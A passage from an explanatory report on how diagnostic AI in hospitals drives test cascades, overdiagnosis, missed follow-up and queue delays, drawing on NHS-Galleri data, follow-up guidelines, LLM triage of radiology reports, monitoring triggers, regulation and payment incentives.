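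| Burden of treatment | 65.4% |
| Financial burden | 57.5% |
| Physical harm | 15.6% |
| Doctor's own time and effort wasted | 69.1% |

These are shares of doctors who remembered such harm, so they don't show how often a finding hurts a patient. The definition of harm was also very broad. Doctors reported harm to the patient or themselves at similar rates in their most recent useful cascades (82%) and their most recent fruitless ones (87%).

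The survey is more informative about why cascades happen. Among doctors who had pursued their most recent finding, 59% said it seemed clinically important, 44% were following local custom and 31% feared a lawsuit. More than half of all respondents knew of no guideline for their finding. A third said that a useful cascade had made them more likely to order the original test again, though some of those cascades probably ended in overdiagnosis.

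### Follow-up can delay other patients

A cascade also affects other patients, because those who are flagged use the same scanners and specialists. The best evidence comes from NHS-Galleri, an English trial of a blood test that checks for signs of many cancers at once. *Cancer Diagnostic Delay Rates Associated With a Population-Based Screening Trial* (Mann, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) compared the 8 English cancer regions that took part with the 13 that did not.

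In the study, a delay meant a wait of more than 28 days for doctors to confirm or rule out a suspected cancer. The main analysis covered 1.88 million referrals for suspected head and neck, lung, and upper digestive cancers.

| Share of referrals delayed | Six months before the trial | First six months of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participating regions | 28.6% | 29.6% |
| Other regions | 28.9% | 26.3% |

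After adjustment, delays were 3.4 percentage points higher than expected in the participating regions (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.0). The gap was 4.8 points in the next six months and was no longer statistically significant after that.

Too few people had positive blood tests to explain the extra delays by filling the queue. Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, report only 722 positive tests in the trial's first round. If the participating regions had their proportional share of referrals, 3.4 points comes to about 3,500 extra delays in the first six months alone.

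Referrals also rose by 23.8 per 100,000 people in those six months. In a combined population of about 20 million, that would be about 4,800 extra referrals (confidence interval about 200 to 9,400). The trial had invited almost 1.5 million people, and the invitations and publicity may have prompted some of them to see their doctors about symptoms. The regions were not chosen at random, so they may also have recovered from the pandemic at different speeds. The study is therefore good evidence that delays rose in the trial regions, but weak evidence that positive tests caused most of them.

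### Does the analogy with AI hold?

The study did not involve diagnostic AI in hospitals. Sumant Ranji, who directs a diagnostic-excellence centre at the University of California, San Francisco, connects it to diagnostic AI in *AI might get you a quicker diagnosis*. He argues that AI could speed up one patient's diagnosis while delaying everyone else's, because it adds no scanners, specialists or biopsy appointments. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether AI-assisted diagnosis leads to more testing.

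Some systems would barely lengthen a queue. In the EAGLE trial, AI raised the share of patients who had a heart ultrasound by only one percentage point, and in MASAI it led to 83 more recalls among some 53,000 women. But the scan reader in Yuhang flagged about one scan in ten, roughly ten times the blood test's rate of positive results. Ranji's warning applies much better to opportunistic scan readers like that one, and to language models that recommend extra tests.

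The follow-up workload is likely to be heaviest just after launch, when a system finds abnormalities that have built up over years. Martin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Modelled impact of a multi-cancer early detection screening programme*, estimated how many extra tests would be needed if 70% of English people aged 50 to 79 had a multi-cancer blood test every year. Some of the researchers work for GRAIL, which makes the blood test.

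| Extra tests per year | First round | Established programme |
|---|---|---|
| CT scans | 174,100 (+2.1%) | 62,320 (+0.8%) |
| Colonoscopies | 42,050 (+6.4%) | 13,730 (+2.1%) |

The first-round load is about three times the load in later rounds. A hospital could spread out a similar surge by launching an AI system one department at a time.

Flagged patients may sometimes deserve a scan or biopsy before people with symptoms. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from Grail on full results*, the geneticist Richard Houlston warns that Grail's blood test could divert scans and biopsies from people with symptoms. Nitzan Rosenfeld, a cancer researcher, points out there that 52% of people with a positive test had cancer, compared with 6% of those whom doctors refer urgently. By that measure, a positive test is a better reason for a scan than the average urgent referral. But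 some cancers found in people without symptoms would never have caused symptoms, so the chance of cancer alone should not decide who goes first.

### How a small surplus becomes a long wait

Suppose a hospital has 100 CT slots a week for suspected cancer and receives 98 referrals a week. A new system adds five flagged patients a week, so the waiting list grows by three patients a week. After six months the list is 78 patients longer, and everyone waits about five and a half more days, whether or not the software flagged them.

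If the flags then fall to two a week, the list stops growing but does not shrink, so the extra wait lasts until the hospital adds capacity. Eight more slots a week would clear the list in about ten weeks. If the hospital had followed up only one of the original five flags each week, 99 patients would have needed the 100 slots and the list would not have grown steadily.

Waits can rise sharply even when there are enough slots on average, because patients arrive irregularly. In the simplest queueing model, with *u* as the share of capacity in use:

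Average number of patients waiting or being scanned = u ÷ (1 − u)

This gives 9 patients at 90% of capacity, 19 at 95% and 49 at 98%. An increase of 1% or 2% in scans, like those in the blood-test model, is trivial for a scanner running at half capacity but serious for one that is nearly full. So the committee needs to know how busy its scanners are before it can judge a forecast of extra tests.

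### Many important findings get no follow-up

Hospitals also often make the opposite mistake of failing to follow up abnormal results. Fred Hutch's *Screened, but not finished* (2026) describes research based on the premise that screening prevents cancer deaths only if health systems track abnormal results and act on them in time. *Neoplastic Incidentalomas in the Emergency Department* (Nasta, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports on 53 patients identified with a suspected tumour at an Italian emergency department in one year. The department sent 72% of them straight home, and most discharge summaries had no follow-up plan. Some of these tumours may have caused the symptoms that brought the patient in, which makes the missing plans more worrying.

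In *Clinical Relevance and Follow-Up of Incidental CT Imaging Findings for COVID-19 Diagnosis*, Marty, Kerber and colleagues (2025) reported 94 incidental findings on 683 chest scans in Zurich and concluded that doctors had ignored 45 of them. That overstates the problem, because radiologists had recommended no further evaluation for 25 of the 94. Most of those 25 are probably among the 45, since the published counts would otherwise be hard to reconcile. Doctors therefore probably ignored 20 to 24 of the 69 recommendations for further evaluation, or about a third.

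Organised follow-up can find a lot of disease. At Duke University, three staff members spent a year making sure that patients and doctors knew about unexpected findings on 3,542 examinations. *Knowing When to Respond to Incidental Findings*, from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that 11% of the findings led to a cancer diagnosis and 5% to the discovery of a treatable blood-vessel problem. The programme also led to more than 2,000 follow-up scans. If the 11% applies to all the examinations, that is about five scans per cancer, far fewer than the 195 in the nodule example. Radiologists had already selected these findings as worth pursuing, which probably explains much of the difference. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of these cancers doctors would have found anyway.

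Results like these support the argument that hospitals should change how they respond to findings instead of detecting less. Davenport writes that the harm often comes from what doctors do with uncertain information, not from the test. If so, a hospital could keep a sensitive system and do less about its harmless findings.

That works only if doctors are willing to do nothing. Davenport himself calls it "terrifically hard to unsee something", and a third of the surveyed internists who pursued a finding did so partly because they feared a lawsuit. If a hospital can't get its doctors to agree to leave a finding alone, it would do better to switch off the check that produces it.

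### Agree when to ignore a finding

Written rules make it easier to do nothing. The rules below simplify the Fleischner Society's rules for a single solid lung nodule and the European Society of Endocrinology's rules for nodules in the adrenal gland, which sits above the kidney and makes hormones.

| Finding | Usual response |
|---|---|
| Lung nodule under 6 mm, low-risk patient | None |
| Lung nodule under 6 mm, high-risk patient | Optional CT at 12 months |
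| Lung nodule of 6 to 8 mm | CT at 6 to 12 months, then often at 18 to 24 months |
| Lung nodule over 8 mm | Consider CT at 3 months, PET-CT or biopsy |
| Adrenal nodule of uniform low density on a plain CT | Hormone tests, but no more scans |
| Adrenal nodule over 4 cm that does not look benign | Specialist review, often surgery |

The lung rules do not cover people under 35, people with known cancer or those with weak immune systems. Software can help by measuring the nodule and checking the record for a history of smoking or cancer. But it has to measure accurately, because reading a 5.5-millimetre nodule as 6 millimetres could add two scans. The rules are based mostly on nodules that radiologists noticed unaided. Fainter ones that only software detects may be less dangerous, as with the tiny adenomas that AI finds during colonoscopy.

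Agreeing on rules can reduce both excessive and insufficient follow-up. Scott, Slavotinek and Glasziou (2023), in *First do no harm in responding to incidental imaging findings*, describe a project in which radiologists and other specialists worked together on ovarian cysts. Correct follow-up rose from 50% to 80% of cases, and excessive follow-up fell from 34% to 10%. The remaining cases, presumably those with too little follow-up, fell from 16% to 10%.

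Many findings still have no good follow-up rule, because there are few studies of what happens when doctors leave them alone. Davenport told RSNA that trials should test "ignore" as one of the options. A hospital with a new AI system is well placed to run such a trial, because it regularly sees small findings whose best treatment is uncertain.

### Tell doctors and patients what to expect

In the internists' survey, 66.5% favoured including a recommended next step on the test report, making it the most popular remedy for cascades. Scott and colleagues say that radiologists usually describe a finding only as "likely benign" or "suspicious". A more useful report on the man's nodule might read: "About 1 in 100 nodules like this is cancer. Repeat CT in 6 to 12 months. No biopsy is needed now."

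The percentage has to be calculated from everyone with such a finding, including people whom doctors never investigated. Scott and colleagues cite studies in which 25 to 40% of incidental findings in the thyroid, kidney and several other organs were malignant. They attribute much of the variation between studies to which findings doctors investigated and for how long. But the great majority of thyroid nodules are benign, and a report that used those percentages would frighten many people for no reason.

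The report should also give the chance that the finding will harm the patient, if there is enough evidence to estimate it. For a small thyroid nodule, that chance is far lower than the chance that the nodule is cancerous.

Doctors rarely warn patients about incidental findings before a scan. In one emergency department, a quarter of the CT scans for suspected lung clots showed an unrelated nodule or enlarged lymph gland, and a tenth showed a clot. A doctor could simply tell the patient that the scan is more likely to show something else than a clot, and that most such findings are harmless.

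The same conversation is a good time to ask whether the patient wants to hear about findings that need no action. Davenport argues that doctors who decide this alone take away the patient's right to choose. Asking beforehand respects that right and spares people who would prefer not to know. If the hospital runs opportunistic AI on its scans, patients should also be able to refuse it.

Some patients will want a follow-up scan for reassurance, but it probably won't reassure them much. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* (Waite, Brady and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 14 randomised trials in which tests for symptoms with a low risk of serious illness did very little to reduce patients' anxiety.

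### Use language models to catch forgotten findings

An LLM can read signed reports and list the findings that need follow-up. This mainly helps with neglected findings, since it adds no new detections. Park, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Identification of Incidentalomas Requiring Follow-Up*, tested this on 400 radiology reports from four American hospitals. The models had to label each abnormality as not incidental, incidental but harmless, or incidental and in need of follow-up.

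| Method | F1 score for incidental findings |
|---|---|
| Best older type of language model | 0.70 |
| Agreement between two human annotators | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-20b, told which organ each abnormality was in | 0.79 |
| Majority vote of the best systems | 0.90 |

A score of 0.79 is impressive for a small model. The same model kept suggesting PET-CT to the German cancer specialists, so it may be better suited to sorting existing findings than to recommending tests.

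The test was easier than routine use in two ways. The researchers chose only reports in which other software had found a recommendation for follow-up, so the study provides little evidence about findings that radiologists mentioned without one. Incidental findings were also unusually common in the sample, appearing in 73% of the reports that both annotators read. As with Aidoc's test scans, this high prevalence makes flags look more reliable than they would be in routine use. If a model has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, 80% of its flags are correct when half of all reports contain a finding that needs follow-up, but only 17% are correct when 5% of reports do.

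Someone still has to work through the list, and the NHS-Galleri trial offers a good model. *Clinical referral to the NHS following multi-cancer early detection test results* (Lowenhoff, Dolly and colleagues, 2025) describes how nurses telephoned people with positive tests, then contacted them about once a week until they had an appointment. The nurses also checked that each hospital had received as many referrals as they had sent. Most hospitals had a coordinator who chose the right clinic for each patient. Hospitals where the trial's nurses referred patients straight to clinics instead had about three times as many problems in the first year, often because the clinic's doctors had never heard of the trial.

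### Decide what to monitor

Monitoring after launch shows whether the silent trial's forecast was right. The trigger values below are examples, and the hospital should set its own before launch.

| Measure | Example of a trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that need follow-up but have none by the due date | More than 10% | Stop new flags of that type until staff catch up |
| Tests and biopsies per confirmed case | Twice the forecast | Raise the threshold or drop the condition |
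| Unflagged patients who wait more than 28 days | 2 points above the comparison hospital for two months | Add slots or stop low-risk flags |
| Operations and drug treatments started | A rise with no fall in advanced disease after three years | Independent review for overdiagnosis |
| Advanced cancers per 1,000 patients | No fall after three years | Withdraw the check unless it has shown another benefit |

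Hospitals should count advanced cancers instead of relying on the share of cancers they catch early. Finding more harmless early cancers raises that share even if nobody benefits. In the last round of the NHS-Galleri trial, 62.8% of cancers in the tested group were at stage I or II, compared with 59.9% in the control group. But over the whole trial, 706 people in the tested group and 688 in the control group had a stage III or IV cancer of the 12 main types, so the trial missed its primary goal.

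Cancers also need to be counted separately by stage. The tested group had fewer stage IV cancers (341 against 394) but more stage III cancers (360 against 287). This could mean that the test found some cancers before they spread further, and a combined count would hide that.

Small hospitals will see too few cancers to judge a system quickly. Suppose the forecast for six months is 30 biopsies and 6 cancers, and the hospital records 45 biopsies and 3 cancers. Chance alone would produce three or fewer cancers about 15% of the time, so the shortfall is weak evidence of a problem, but it would produce 45 or more biopsies less than 1% of the time. Biopsies and waiting times are therefore better early warnings. Assessing cancer stage and survival takes several years and preferably data from several hospitals.

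A comparison group makes these measures easier to interpret. The hospital could switch the system on in randomly chosen departments first, then compare them with the rest. This comparison works well for biopsies and diagnoses but badly for waiting times, because the departments share scanners. If flagged patients lengthen the queue, both groups wait longer and the comparison shows no difference. The hospital therefore needs waiting times from another hospital without the system, just as Mann and colleagues needed regions outside the trial.

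If the hospital withdraws a system, it still has to finish following up the patients already flagged. It should set aside money and staff for this from the start.

### What American and European rules require

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals, let them independently review the basis for its advice, and work from ordinary medical information without analysing images or signals such as ECGs. Software that reads scans is therefore a device, while an LLM that comments on a doctor's notes may not be. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on how it applies these conditions.

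Most diagnostic AI devices reach the American market once the maker shows they are as safe and effective as a similar product already on sale. The evidence is usually accuracy tests like Aidoc's, and the maker does not generally have to count the biopsies that follow or estimate overdiagnosis. After launch, makers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but few doctors would think to report an unnecessary operation that followed a correct flag.

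In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published advice asking hospitals to reduce missed diagnoses, unnecessary testing and overdiagnosis together. Hospitals can ignore this advice without penalty, so Waite and colleagues go too far in calling it in effect a federal mandate.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment, as most diagnostic software does. Makers must state the system's accuracy, manage its risks and monitor it after sale. Hospitals must assign trained staff to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it and tell the maker if they believe it endangers health. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties for AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028. EU medical device law already requires makers to weigh clinical benefits against risks and to keep collecting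 evidence after launch.

None of these rules specifically requires anyone to measure cascades, overdiagnosis or delays to other patients. A hospital that wants those figures has to collect them itself or require the vendor to provide them under its contract.

### How payment changes the incentives

In the nodule example, patients and insurers pay the $890,000, which is income for a hospital that charges for each test. Such a hospital has a financial reason to follow up harmless findings. A hospital with a fixed yearly budget has a financial reason to do less follow-up, and may neglect findings that matter. The Korean clinics that sold thyroid scans as an extra show how much payment per scan can increase detection.

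Doctors themselves give payment little weight. In a survey by Ganguli and colleagues, 16% of internists thought that paying for value instead of volume would limit the harm from cascades, while 42% favoured malpractice reform. Trainees were more hopeful about payment reform than senior doctors (24% against 9%). But doctors may underestimate how much payment affects their own habits.

Avoiding a scan also saves less money than its price suggests. *Beyond Imaging Overuse* (Carriero, D'Argenzio and colleagues, 2026) points out that the staff, scanner and building cost much the same with or without that scan. The main gain is the free slot, and its value depends on whether it goes to a patient who needs it more.

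The way the AI is paid for can also affect how many findings it produces. In 2020 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 extra per patient for using a stroke-detection tool. Paying hospitals for each use encourages them to run the software on more patients, and paying the vendor for each finding would give it a reason to lower the threshold for flagging one. A flat yearly fee avoids both problems. The contract could also reduce that fee if false flags in the hospital's log exceed the forecast.
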